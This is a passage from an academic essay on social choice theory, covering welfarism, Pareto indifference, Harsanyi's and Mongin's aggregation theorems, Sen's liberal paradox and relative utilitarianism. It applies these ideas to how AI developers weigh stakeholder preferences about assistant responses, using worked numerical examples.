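When no two outcomes give every stakeholder the same utility, as in the lock example, every ordering of the outcomes satisfies Pareto indifference. The rule with the 2-point bonus for warnings ranks B first, then C, then A. This corresponds to ranking the utility vectors (3, 3, 3), then (6, 1, 3), then (1, 4, 3), so the rule counts as welfarist for this profile. Ranking the three responses alphabetically or by length would also satisfy single-profile welfarism, even though it ignores everyone's utility.

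### Richer sets of outcomes

A defender of the single-profile approach can reply that three responses are too few. Suppose every response with a warning has a counterpart without one that gives each stakeholder the same utility. Pareto indifference then rules out the bonus within a single profile, so variety among the outcomes can replace the variety among profiles that the full theorem relies on.

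In the 1970s, Kemp and Ng, Parks, and Pollak used this idea to answer Samuelson on his own terms, by proving versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile. As Fleurbaey and Mongin present it, Pollak's version requires every possible pattern of individual rankings of three options to occur among some three of the actual outcomes. This is demanding because ten people can rank three options in about 138 billion combined ways, so there would have to be more than 5,000 outcomes even if no pattern occurred twice.

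These theorems also assume a strong form of neutrality. If each person ranks $x$ against $y as they rank $z$ against $w$, society must also rank $x$ against $y$ as it ranks $z$ against $w$. Together with weak Pareto, this leads to a dictator. Samuelson attacked neutrality with an example about dividing 100 chocolates between two people. Suppose the first person has all of them, and it would be better to give one to the second. The first person prefers to keep the chocolates and the second prefers to receive them, whether one or all 100 change hands, so by neutrality it would also be better to give the second person everything. Samuelson's objection is a good one, but it applies only to rules that take rankings as their input. The neutrality that follows from Pareto indifference requires equal treatment only for pairs with the same utility vectors, and the sum and the minimum both satisfy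 it.

Richness also allows a single-profile version of anonymity. The usual condition compares the social ranking before and after two people trade utility functions, which takes two profiles. Blackorby and colleagues instead compare two outcomes in the same profile. Their condition requires a tie if facts about society as a whole are the same in both outcomes and the only difference is that people have swapped utilities and any other personal facts that might matter, such as whether they work hard. The ranking can still favour people for working hard, but it can't favour someone simply because of who they are.

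Their example has two people and three outcomes:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | utility 1, works hard | utility 0, doesn't work hard |
| $y$ | utility 0, works hard | utility 1, doesn't work hard |
| $z$ | utility 0, doesn't work hard | utility 1, works hard |

If only $x$ and $y$ exist, a planner can rank $x$ higher because it rewards the hard worker. Pareto indifference and anonymity don't rule this out, because the utility vectors differ and the two people haven't swapped places completely. Once $z$ is added, $x$ and $z$ tie by anonymity, because the two people have traded everything, and $z$ and $y$ tie by Pareto indifference, because the utilities are the same. So $x$ and $y$ must tie, and the planner can no longer rank $x$ higher for rewarding hard work. In general, if the set of outcomes always contains enough of these complete swaps, the two conditions together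 are equivalent to ranking outcomes by an ordering of attainable utility vectors that treats people equally.

Someone who believes in rewarding effort will object to the tie between $y$ and $z$. Both give person 2 the higher utility, but only in $z$ has that person worked for it. The richness condition provides a case in which the planner can't avoid this disagreement, though it doesn't settle it. Whether such cases exist depends on the outcomes. No response to the lock question makes the bystander the one who is locked out. A policy that covers many conversations is more likely to provide such a case, because a person may be the user in one conversation and the bystander in another.

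### Harsanyi's theorem

Lotteries over outcomes also add variety to a single profile, and they lead to a much stronger conclusion. An assistant that refuses half the time and answers in full half the time offers a lottery between A and C. Such lotteries are realistic because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A person has *expected-utility preferences* if, for some utility function, they always prefer the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average utility.

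The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used these preferences to argue for utilitarianism. Harsanyi began by conceding that the older idea of adding up measurable, comparable utilities had not withstood its critics, and that Bergson had replaced it with a function of any form the observer liked. The theorem shows that this freedom nearly disappears once there is risk. As Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states it, suppose that every stakeholder has expected-utility preferences, that the planner does too, and that Pareto indifference holds for lotteries. Then the planner's utility $w$ is a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities plus a constant:

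$$w = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_nu_n + b.$$

Pareto indifference implies that the planner's utility for a lottery can depend only on the lottery's utility vector. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages their utility vectors. It also averages the planner's utilities for them, because the planner has expected-utility preferences. So $w$ must map the average of two utility vectors to the average of the planner's utilities, and the only functions that do this have the form above.

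For a two-person example, we can remove the operator from the lock question and add a response E, which gives general advice and a warning. The numbers now represent preferences over lotteries. The user's numbers for A, B and C are 1, 3 and 6, which means that the user is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 40% chance of C and a 60% chance of A, since 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.

| Response | User | Bystander | Sum | Sum plus bonus for warnings |
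|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B: answer with a warning | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| C: answer in full | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| E: general advice with a warning | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 8 |

A coin toss between A and C gives the user an average utility of 3.5 and the bystander an average of 2.5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and E. The planner must be indifferent too, so the planner's utility for E must be halfway between those for A and C. The sum meets this requirement because it gives E a utility of 6, which is halfway between 5 and 7, but the rule with the bonus gives E a utility of 8.

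Without E, the rule with the bonus would have passed. When A, B and C are the only responses, no two different lotteries give both people the same average utilities, so Pareto indifference again has nothing to apply to. The planner's utilities of 5, 8 and 7 are then a weighted sum like any other:

$$w = 7 \times \text{user} + 11 \times \text{bystander} - 46.$$

The developer's liking for warnings now looks like extra concern for the bystander. In the second town, where B has the vector (6, 1) and C has (3, 3), suppose that A still has (1, 4). The same rule gives the responses 5, 9 and 6, which requires weights of −1 for the user and −3 for the bystander, plus a constant of 18. Pareto indifference allows negative weights, so a planner can satisfy every assumption of the theorem and still count people's utility against them. (A stronger Pareto condition, applied to lotteries, excludes this.)

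### What do these utilities measure?

According to Mongin, Sen thought that a derivation of utilitarianism should define individual utilities independently and fix the weights without reference to the particular utilities being added, and that Harsanyi's theorem does neither. The two towns illustrate the complaint about weights, since one rule has weights of 7 and 11 for one profile and −1 and −3 for another.

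John Weymark developed the complaint about utilities. A person with expected-utility preferences chooses as if maximising the average of some function, but we don't have to use that function to measure how well off the person is. Suppose that the user's well-being is 1, 3 and 6, as in the table, but the bystander's is the square of the number in the table, which gives 16 for A, 9 for B and 1 for C. The bystander makes the same choices between lotteries as before, and we would describe her as cautious about risks to her well-being. The sum of the numbers in the table ranks C first, then B, then A. The sum of well-being is 17 for A, 12 for B and 7 for C, which reverses the ranking.

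A planner who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions must therefore rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, but those utilities may not measure well-being or strength of preference. If they measure neither, calling the ranking utilitarian is misleading.

The weights also depend on how each person's utilities are scaled, so equal weights within a single profile are no evidence of equal treatment. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number leaves their preferences over lotteries unchanged. If we multiply the user's utilities by 7 and the bystander's by 11, the developer's rule gives both people a weight of 1 but still ranks the responses in the same order.

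Harsanyi disagreed with criticism like Weymark's. He thought we study choices under risk precisely to find out how much different things matter to a person. Mongin reports that most decision theorists reject this, and that the evidence is largely against it when experimenters measure strength of preference in some other way. He concludes that only a normative claim could link choices under risk to strength of preference. For instance, one could argue that a planner *ought* to weigh a person's interests as that person does when facing risks. That seems reasonable, but it is a further moral premise that isn't part of the theorem.

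### Mongin's version with many profiles

Mongin's own theorem resolves the complaint about weights. It applies to rules that handle every profile of expected-utility functions over lotteries on at least three outcomes. If the planner has expected-utility preferences for each profile, and the rule satisfies Pareto indifference and independence, then a single list of weights works for every profile. The only other lists that work are positive multiples of it.

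The developer's rule fails here because its weights would have to be 7 and 11 in one town and −1 and −3 in the other. Mongin can also use the ordinary anonymity condition, which makes the weights equal. This differs from the earlier rescaling because the weights must now stay equal when the profile changes.

The theorem is perhaps most useful for ruling out some social rankings. Suppose a planner ranks lotteries by the lowest average utility that anyone gets. A and C tie, since each leaves someone at 1. But a coin toss between them gives the two people 3.5 and 2.5, so the planner prefers it to both A and C. No one with expected-utility preferences can do that, because a mixture of two equally good outcomes must be exactly as good as each of them. Mongin suggests using the theorem this way against someone who accepts its assumptions but wants to give priority to the worst off. The natural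 response is to deny that the planner should have expected-utility preferences. An egalitarian may think the coin toss is fairer than either A or C because it gives both people a chance.

Mongin's theorem is only a partial reply to Sen. It leaves open whether the utilities measure anything that a utilitarian should add up, which Mongin calls perhaps the most vexing of the unsolved questions. The theorem also no longer works within one actual population, because independence fixes the weights by linking the rankings for different profiles. A defender of the single-profile approach wanted to avoid such links.

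### One rule, used many times

Samuelson's critics thought his appeal to a single profile was a distraction. Sen and Arrow both pointed out that he never said which profile it had to be. He wanted every society to have a social ranking, so he already had something like a rule for all profiles, but he rejected any requirement that the rankings for different societies be consistent with each other. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree that the number of profiles was never the real issue, although they side with Samuelson in denying that Arrow's theorem refutes his theory.

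It is hard to see why consistency with other profiles should matter for a one-off decision. But AI developers rarely make one-off decisions. They choose a procedure for turning feedback into a model before they have the feedback, and then they reuse the procedure. Not all forms of reuse support the same conclusion.

Reuse over many *prompts* doesn't necessarily create many profiles. The developer can treat a whole policy, with a response for every prompt, as one outcome. Each stakeholder then has a single utility function over policies, so there is only one profile. But nobody can report such a function, because even 100 prompts with four possible responses each give more than $10^{60}$ policies. The developer therefore has to construct utilities for policies from judgements of single responses, for example by summing them across prompts, which requires an assumption that isn't in the data.

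Alternatively, the developer could rank all prompt-response pairs together. If full answers to a lock question and a medical question both had the utility vector (6, 1, 3), Pareto indifference would make them tie. Rankings for different prompts would then have to agree, even without assuming independence. But a developer never has to choose between an answer about locks and an answer about medicine. Reward models trained only on choices between responses to the same prompt don't compare them either. Only score differences within a prompt matter in that training, so the scores for one prompt don't constrain those for another. A reward model can therefore favour warnings in answers about locks and disfavour them in answers about medicine, even when the utilities are identical. A developer who objects to this needs a separate principle of consistency between prompts.

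Reuse across different *populations* does create many profiles. A developer that sets defaults separately for 19 countries has 19 profiles, and it will have more when it surveys new people next year. It could pool everyone into one profile, but then people in one country would help set the defaults in all the others. If the groups differ in size, the developer also needs conditions beyond the welfarism theorem, which assumes a fixed list of stakeholders.

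A rule can cover many profiles without using the same ordering of utility vectors for all of them. Fleurbaey and Mongin give an example, a rule for dividing goods that is close to one Samuelson sketched. For each possible division, the rule finds the fraction of the entire stock that each person would consider as good as their own share. It then ranks the divisions by the smallest of these fractions. A planner can apply this rule to any society with ordinary preferences over goods. It satisfies Pareto indifference and has no dictator. But because it uses people's preferences about bundles that are in neither of the divisions being compared, it violates independence, and its ordering of utility vectors changes with the profile.

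The best argument for a stronger condition comes from repeated rounds of feedback from the same people. Suppose the developer uses relative utilitarianism, and the assistant switches from answering with a warning to answering in full because the bystander rates refusals higher in the second round. If the bystander asks why, the developer has to tell her that nobody changed their mind about either response, and that the assistant switched because she now likes refusals more. Independence would prevent this and would also let an auditor check the ranking of two responses without collecting ratings of all the others.

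These are practical advantages, but a relative utilitarian can answer the bystander example. The bystander's new rating shows that the difference between the two responses is a smaller part of what is at stake for her than it seemed. If that is a good reason to give the difference less weight, the switch is a correct response to new information.

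## The case that utilities leave out what matters

A planner who considers only the actual profile doesn't need independence but still needs Pareto indifference. This condition ranks two outcomes equally whenever they give everyone the same utilities, even if they differ in a way that seems to matter. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write to a neighbour and persuade her to leave a shared parking space free for a week. The assistant can give the real reason, that the user's brother is visiting, or invent a sick relative. The neighbour agrees either way and never finds out about the lie. If both messages have the utility vector (5, 3), with the user's utility first, they tie under Pareto indifference. Many people would say that the honest message is better because the other one deceives her. They might say something similar about a promise that the assistant breaks after everyone else has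 forgotten it, or about private messages that it reads without permission and never uses.

A welfarist can reply that the lie is bad for the neighbour even if she never learns of it, so the two vectors aren't really equal. This reply requires a broad account of well-being. Blackorby and colleagues want a broad account too, but they are also attracted to the view that a person is equally well off in two outcomes if her experiences are the same in both. On that view, an undiscovered lie doesn't make her worse off. Even if the lie does count as a harm, the problem returns in a slightly different case. If the lie lowers her utility by 1 point, a small gift sent with the false message could raise it by 1 point without changing the user's utility. The vectors would be equal again, and Pareto indifference would again require a tie. Anyone who thinks the gift doesn't settle her complaint about the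 lie has to reject Pareto indifference.

### Sen's objections

Sen used a more violent example against Pareto indifference. Blackorby and colleagues summarise it with these utilities:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 is hungry and person 2 has plenty | 40 | 100 |
| Person 2 gives person 1 some food | 70 | 80 |
| Person 1, a sadist, tortures person 2 instead | 70 | 80 |

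The gift of food raises both the sum and the minimum of utilities, so a utilitarian and someone who ranks by the minimum both favour it over doing nothing. Torture has the same utility vector as the gift, so anyone who favours the gift and accepts Pareto indifference must also favour the torture over doing nothing.

Blackorby and colleagues reply that our intuition about torture depends on what torture does to people. Its victims suffer terribly, often for many years, but in the table torture is no worse for person 2 than losing some food, and torturing person 2 can replace decent nutrition for person 1. They add that no reasonable government would permit just one named person to torture another, and that permitting torture more generally would have disastrous indirect effects.

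This is a good reply to the torture example, since it's hard to trust an intuition about numbers this strange. It works less well for the parking space, where the numbers are ordinary. The point about indirect effects applies to the parking space too, because a developer chooses a policy rather than a single message. If assistants often lied, people would stop believing them. A welfarist can oppose a policy of lying for that reason, but would not object to a policy that allowed only lies without such effects.

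Other objections start from claims that aren't about well-being. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) gives the example of a woman who demands the same pay as the men in her job. Her reason can simply be that she does the same work, rather than that she is worse off than they are. Sen finds it hard to believe that such demands are only indirect ways of promoting well-being.

None of this requires us to ignore utilities. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, consider the view that something matters only if somebody wants it, but not in proportion to how much they want it. One drawback they note is that something could be very valuable as long as one person wants it slightly, then lose all its value when that desire disappears. Even this view conflicts with welfarism, which Sen calls an extreme position because it excludes all information except utilities.

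### The liberal paradox

Sen's best-known argument concerns weak Pareto, under which one outcome is socially better than another if everyone prefers it. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) starts from private matters, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which society should leave to you even if a majority would like you to choose differently. The formal condition is very weak, requiring only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of outcomes.

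Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) describes the usual example, which has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

The choice between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it is Lewd's, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". The choice between Prude reading it and nobody reading it is Prude's, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so weak Pareto ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". These rankings form a cycle, so no ordering can satisfy all three.

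The same problem can arise when an assistant deals with people outside the conversation. Suppose a journalist asks for a true story about recovering from addiction, and the assistant knows two, Ana's and Ben's. Ben wants to help other addicts and thinks Ana's story would do this best, but he would rather have his own told than neither. Ana would prefer the assistant to tell neither, but she would rather have her own story told than Ben's, because she fears the attention would make him relapse. If each person decides whether the assistant may tell their own story, then telling Ben's ranks above telling neither, and telling neither ranks above telling Ana's. An assistant that respects these decisions tells Ben's story, although both of them prefer Ana's.

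The assistant could ask Ana again. Once she knows that it will otherwise tell Ben's story, she might let it use hers, and then it would violate nobody's rights. But this solution works only if consent can affect the ranking. If Ana cares only about whose story is told, then telling hers with her permission has the same utility vector as telling it without, so Pareto indifference ranks the two equally.

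Rights like these conflict with formal welfarism even without weak Pareto. Suppose Ben's preference always decides between his story and neither. On an unrestricted domain, those two outcomes can have any utility vectors, and a welfarist rule must rank every other pair with the same vectors in the same way. So Ben's preference decides every pair, which makes him a dictator. The same reasoning makes Ana a dictator. They can't both be dictators, because they disagree when one outcome has the vector (1, 0) and another has (0, 1).

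Blackorby and colleagues answer that rights shouldn't be unconditional. They argue that we usually justify a right partly by saying that the choice affects its holder much more than anyone else, which is true in some profiles and false in others. In their version of the paradox, two friends decide whether to see a violent film. If each is affected only by their own choice, their rights cause no conflict. The conflict appears when each friend's utility also depends on what the other sees, which also weakens the case for the rights.

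The trouble with this answer is that people most need a right when others care a lot about what they do. A right to read what you like doesn't protect you much if you lose it when your neighbours object. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of the paradox in the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. Roughly, on that account, you aren't free if your choices depend on other people's goodwill. It is hard to see how someone with that view could accept rights that depend on the profile.

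The answer is stronger if the utilities measure well-being rather than preference. Lewd's reading may disgust Prude without making Prude's life much worse. Most private choices mainly affect the well-being of the person who makes them, so the paradox would be rare. But utilities defined this way have to leave out much of what people say they want.

### Preferences about other people

Much of what people want from AI models concerns other people's conversations. Nearly all the answers in OpenAI's survey were preferences of this kind. Some were probably judgements about what would help the user, some were moral views, and some may have been disapproval of other people's tastes. A ranking of four responses doesn't distinguish between these.

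A developer who counts all such preferences can keep the axioms as they are. Pareto indifference even becomes easier to accept, because if a single stakeholder dislikes assistants that lie, the two parking messages no longer have equal utilities and the condition doesn't apply. But then the honest message ranks higher only because someone happens to care. If the assistant publishes the neighbour's private letters and seven strangers each gain 1 point from reading them, a sum of utilities counts their gain as larger than her loss of 6. A conversation with an assistant may affect only a few people, while thousands have an opinion about it.

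The philosopher John Rawls similarly objected that a utilitarian has to count the pleasure some people take in others having less liberty, just like any other pleasure. Rawls thought this pleasure wrong in itself. Sen points out that we reject welfarism even if we only disregard such pleasures, or give them somewhat less weight than equally intense pleasures from food or work.

Even some utilitarians want to exclude certain preferences. In a chapter of Sen and Williams's book, Harsanyi rules out those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that utilitarian concern for others rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another.

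Screening can make a rule violate the Pareto axioms for the original utilities. Suppose the user wants to complain to the neighbour about noise. A polite letter gives the user 4 points and the neighbour 3. A cruel letter reduces the noise less, so the user gets only 2 points from quieter evenings, plus 2 from the neighbour's humiliation. The neighbour hates the cruel letter but has to change less, so she also gets 3. Both letters therefore have the vector (4, 3), but screening removes the user's points from humiliation and leaves the cruel letter with (2, 3). A rule that adds the screened utilities ranks the polite letter higher, by 7 to 5. This rule satisfies Pareto indifference for the screened utilities but violates it for the original ones. If the cruel letter becomes 0.5 better for each person, both prefer it, but the rule still ranks it lower, by 7 to 6, so it also violates weak Pareto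 for the original utilities.

Independence holds if the developer screens each outcome using only facts about that outcome, but it can fail if the developer infers malice from the whole pattern of a person's ratings. A new rating of a third letter could then change the weight given to the user's preference between the first two letters.

Screening therefore applies the axioms to revised utilities. The theorem still holds for these, but somebody has to decide what to remove, and that decision depends on people's motives, which the original utilities don't contain. Harsanyi concedes that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarianism. Hammond, in the same book, also revises utilities to account for rights, and grants that the result "may bear little relation to individual preferences". Sen and Williams ask how far one can redefine utility this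 way and still keep the theory's name.

Ng (1990) distinguishes *preference welfarism*, in which utilities represent preferences, from *welfare welfarism*, in which they represent welfare or happiness. Welfare welfarism gives little weight to most opinions about strangers, but it still needs a filter, because a sadist's pleasure counts as welfare.

Removing every preference about other people from survey data on model behaviour would leave almost nothing. It seems better to treat many of these answers as evidence about what is good for users, or as moral views to consider on their merits, than as the respondents' own interests.

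### Letting other information vary

In the standard welfarism theorem, only utilities change between profiles. Other facts about an outcome, such as whether it involves a lie, stay fixed, so it is hard to tell how a rule uses them. In *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, Blackorby and colleagues remove this limitation by including other information about every outcome in each profile, alongside utilities. This can include facts about society, such as whether the press is free, and about individuals, such as whether they work hard. Their domain contains every combination of utilities and other information.

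Their version of independence is also more permissive, because the ranking of two outcomes may depend on other information about those two as well as on the utilities. For example, it allows a rule that adds utilities and subtracts 2 points if the assistant lies. But that rule violates Pareto indifference, which still requires a tie whenever the utilities are equal, even if the other information differs. Blackorby and colleagues derive the same conclusion from these conditions as before, so the other information makes no difference to the ranking.

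The proof is easiest with four outcomes. Here they are four messages that the assistant could send:

| Profile | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 3), honest | (7, 2), false | anything | anything |
| 1 | (5, 3), honest | (7, 2), false | (5, 3), false | (7, 2), honest |
| 2 | (5, 3), false | (7, 2), honest | (5, 3), false | (7, 2), honest |
| End | (5, 3), false | (7, 2), honest | anything | anything |

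Suppose a rule initially ranks the first message above the second, as the rule with the penalty does by 8 to 7. Independence requires the same ranking in profile 1. Pareto indifference requires the first message to tie with the third there, and the second with the fourth, so the third ranks above the fourth. The third must also rank above the fourth in profile 2, by independence, and the same ties put the first message above the second there. Independence then requires the first message to rank above the second at the end, although the first is now the false one. The rule with the penalty instead ranks the second message higher, by 9 to 6, so it must violate one of the conditions. It violates Pareto indifference in profile 1, where it ranks the first message above the third.

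A critic can object to that step, because the first and third messages in profile 1 have the same utilities and differ only in honesty, like the two messages about the parking space. Anyone who preferred the honest message about the parking space will deny that the first and third messages tie.

Still, the theorem does more than restate its premise. It rules out the compromise view that honesty makes no difference when utilities are equal, but that a loss should count for more when a lie causes it.

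We can weaken Pareto indifference to require a tie only when two outcomes match in both their utilities and their other information. The rule with the penalty then satisfies every condition. The standard proof still works if we replace utility vectors with complete descriptions, each made up of a utility vector and the other information, and it shows that there must be a single ordering of these descriptions. A developer who accepts the weaker condition can count lies against a response, but must count them the same way for every profile and can't favour a response for reasons outside the description.

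This gives up Goodin's idea that a socially better outcome must be better for someone, and Blackorby and colleagues would object to that. But a critic who thinks that lies matter in themselves already rejects the idea.

### Does rejecting welfarism make everyone worse off?

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell tried to show that this rejection has a high price. In 2001 they argued that any social ranking that isn't welfarist must sometimes violate weak Pareto, which is harder to give up than Pareto indifference. Their theorem concerns a single profile and a social ranking that is an ordering. It has three further assumptions:

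- Outcomes include amounts of a divisible good, such as money.
- Everyone is better off if all of them receive the same extra amount of it.
- The social ranking is continuous in this good, so a small enough change in people's money can't reverse a strict ranking.

Suppose a planner ranks the honest parking message above the false one, although both have the utility vector (5, 3). Now suppose both people also receive the same small payment in the outcome with the false message. If the payment is small enough, continuity implies that the honest message still ranks higher. But both people are now better off with the lie, so weak Pareto requires the opposite ranking. For example, if the payment is worth 0.5 to each person, the rule with the 2-point penalty gives the lie a score of 7 and honesty a score of 8.

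The step from weak Pareto and continuity to Pareto indifference resembles d'Aspremont and Gevers's result for an unrestricted domain, but it needs only one profile. The rest of the argument follows from the equivalence between Pareto indifference and single-profile welfarism. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, credits Weymark with observing that this equivalence needs a transitive social ranking. Without transitivity, the honest and false parking messages could tie, and the false one could tie with not writing, while the honest one ranked above not writing.

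A critic of welfarism can therefore give up continuity and use honesty to choose between responses only when their sums of utilities are equal. But honesty would then matter very little, just as company tradition would if it were used only to break ties.

The alternative is to accept some violations of weak Pareto, and Sen thinks taking liberty seriously may require this. How bad such violations are depends on what the utilities measure. If they represent fully informed preferences, the neighbour would choose the lie and the payment while knowing all the facts, and it's hard to see who could object to them. If they represent well-being, weak Pareto can favour deceiving her for her own good even if she would refuse, so rejecting it seems much more reasonable.

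Kaplow and Shavell's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only a single profile. Relative utilitarianism, for example, satisfies weak Pareto but isn't welfarist in the full theorem's sense. Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang made this reply in 2003, using a fairness-based rule that satisfies weak Pareto and violates independence. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem also doesn't apply where outcomes include no money or similar good, as with three possible answers to a question about locks.

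### Including rights in the vector

Nebel notes that each person's entry in the vector can be any kind of object, not just a utility. It could include which of the person's rights an outcome respects, or how deserving the person is. In the parking example, the neighbour's entry would be "3, not deceived" for the honest message and "3, deceived" for the false one. These entries differ, so Pareto indifference no longer requires a tie between the two messages.

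Nebel calls the resulting view *individualism*. It implies that a choice should depend only on facts about individuals, though these need not be facts about their welfare. Nebel thinks that many critics of welfarism, including Sen, could accept this, but that some could not. The philosopher G. E. Moore, for instance, thought a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. In Blackorby and colleagues' framework, a free press is likewise a fact about society and not about any one person.

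This is a large concession to the critics, because if the same theorem works for lists of rights, it can't be a reason to think that only well-being matters. The remaining requirement is consistency, meaning that one ordering should apply to every profile, and many critics of welfarism can accept that. Rankings of AI behaviour could then follow a single ordering without depending only on stakeholders' utilities.

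The wider interpretation has drawbacks, though. We can't add "5" and "3, deceived" without deciding how bad deception is compared with a loss of utility. A developer would also need data on whether each response deceives someone or violates a right, which ratings alone don't provide. Finally, we have to limit what an entry can contain. If each person's entry described the whole outcome, no two different outcomes would have the same vector. Pareto indifference would then never apply, so even the 2-point bonus for warnings would satisfy it.

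### Are preferences too thin?

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that utility functions and preference orderings contain too little information about what people value, whatever rule we then apply to them. Someone may put career before relationships because of ambition or social pressure, or use an app heavily because of enjoyment or addiction, but the preference is the same whatever the cause. Economists and philosophers have proposed ways to correct such preferences, for instance by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that each correction relies on a judgement from outside the preferences about which conditions distort a choice.

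Edelman and colleagues also object that preferences leave out people's reasons for them. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because it helps people find the truth, and another ranks them the other way because harmful speech threatens people's dignity. The groups could debate these reasons, but their rankings alone make the disagreement look like a difference in taste. Similarly, bowing expresses respect because of a shared practice, which a private utility for bowing doesn't capture. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions can technically include concern for others and for norms, but they think this is often a poor explanation of how people act on those concerns.

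Their alternative is *thick models of value*, which place some structure on what can count as a value without fixing which values people should hold. In one existing method, a person's values consist of what they pay attention to when making a meaningful choice. A user who asks about health might turn out to want vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Other versions require a value to be part of living well and not merely a means to something else, or require that people be able to justify a norm to each other. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations.

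The best reply is that a utility function doesn't have to record why an outcome is good for someone. It summarises a conclusion, and whoever constructs it can use any evidence. D'Aspremont and Gevers's observer settles on the utility functions before applying the theory, and could naturally consider reasons, context and signs of addiction at that stage. A thick model could help a welfarist estimate these utilities. The ratings of criteria in OpenAI's CoVal dataset are already a small step towards this.

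Discussing reasons can also help people find better options. If the two groups discuss free speech, they might discover a moderation policy that protects both open debate and the people whom harmful speech threatens. That adds an outcome to the list, one both groups may prefer. But if they still disagree, the developer has to choose a policy, and better descriptions of the groups' values don't determine how to weigh one group's loss against the other's gain.

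This reply fully answers the argument about reasons only if every good reason concerns how well someone's life goes. Edelman and colleagues doubt this because they think people often act on shared norms without expecting any individual benefit. A norm against lying may be one of these. If it gives the assistant a reason to send the honest parking message even when the lie would leave nobody worse off, a better estimate of the utilities won't help, and the objection is again to Pareto indifference.

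## The case for letting other outcomes count

Critics of Pareto indifference want a social ranking to reflect facts besides utilities. Other critics accept a ranking based only on utilities, but they reject independence, under which the social ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities for those two. They want people's utilities for other outcomes to count too. In the lock example, the bystander assigns a utility of 4 to a refusal and 3 to an answer with a warning. These critics want to know how she rates all the other outcomes before they decide how much that 1-point difference matters.

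### Other outcomes as a measuring stick

The best-known rule of this kind is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. Other outcomes matter because each person's worst and best outcomes set the 0 and the 1.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They weaken independence because it rules out evidence they think we need. If we can only use people's preferences, they argue, we can't say that the bystander prefers B to C more strongly than the user prefers C to B without looking at how each person compares B and C with other outcomes.

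Preferences between lotteries can supply these comparisons. In the lock example, moving from B to C raises the user's rescaled utility by 0.6 and lowers the bystander's by 0.67. Neither number would mean anything without A, the user's worst outcome and the bystander's best.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls imposing independence on ethical methods of aggregating preferences an unfortunate idea. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, retell Pearce's example of a kindergarten with five children. Under option $x$, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option $y$, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five prefer $x$, and someone who knew only that might choose it. Peitler and Schlag add four more outcomes. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and the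 others get 1,001 toys. Losing one toy is almost nothing compared with dying, so $y$ scores nearly 5 on the rescaled utilities and $x$ scores 4.

This example is a strong objection to Arrow's version of independence, which counts only people's rankings of the two options. It is a much weaker objection to the version in the welfarism theorem, which lets the ranking of $x$ and $y$ depend on everyone's utilities for both. If those utilities measure well-being on a common scale, the fifth child's utility is far lower under $x$, and the sum already favours $y$. Other outcomes are needed to compare the sizes of people's gains and losses only if the utilities aren't on a common scale.

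### A weaker independence condition

Defenders of relative utilitarianism want only some changes of opinion to affect the social ranking. Dhillon and Mertens say their main change to Arrow's condition is to drop the requirement that social preferences ignore the strength of people's preferences. They replace the condition with *independence of redundant alternatives*. An outcome is redundant, relative to a smaller set of outcomes, if there is a lottery over that set that everyone finds exactly as good as the outcome. The new condition requires that the ranking within the smaller set not depend on people's preferences about redundant outcomes.

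Response E in the two-person lock example is redundant because both people find it exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C. If they change their minds and find E as good as an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of A, its vector becomes (5, 1.6). E is still redundant, so the condition requires the ranking of A, B and C to stay the same. The condition doesn't apply if the bystander's utility for A, the refusal, rises from 4 to 7, because A isn't redundant.

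In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) gives a reason for ignoring redundant outcomes in particular. People could already get the combination of utilities that a redundant outcome offers from lotteries over the other outcomes. Two profiles that differ only in such outcomes therefore offer the same possible trade-offs between people, and Brandl thinks a rule should weigh people's utilities the same way in both.

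The weaker condition still stops a planner from giving someone less weight for having what the planner considers bad taste, as Börgers and Choo (2017) show in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*. They combine it with a Pareto condition, anonymity, and a requirement that the relative weight of two people depend only on those two people's preferences. Together these conditions lead to relative utilitarianism, at least for a large class of profiles with three or more people and more than six times as many outcomes as people.

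### Which outcomes set the scale?

Relative utilitarianism needs a list of outcomes, and Peitler and Schlag show two natural candidates. One is the *menu*, the options on offer. The other is the set of all possible alternatives, including those nobody can currently choose. For each candidate, they derive a version of the rule by weakening a different one of Arrow's assumptions.

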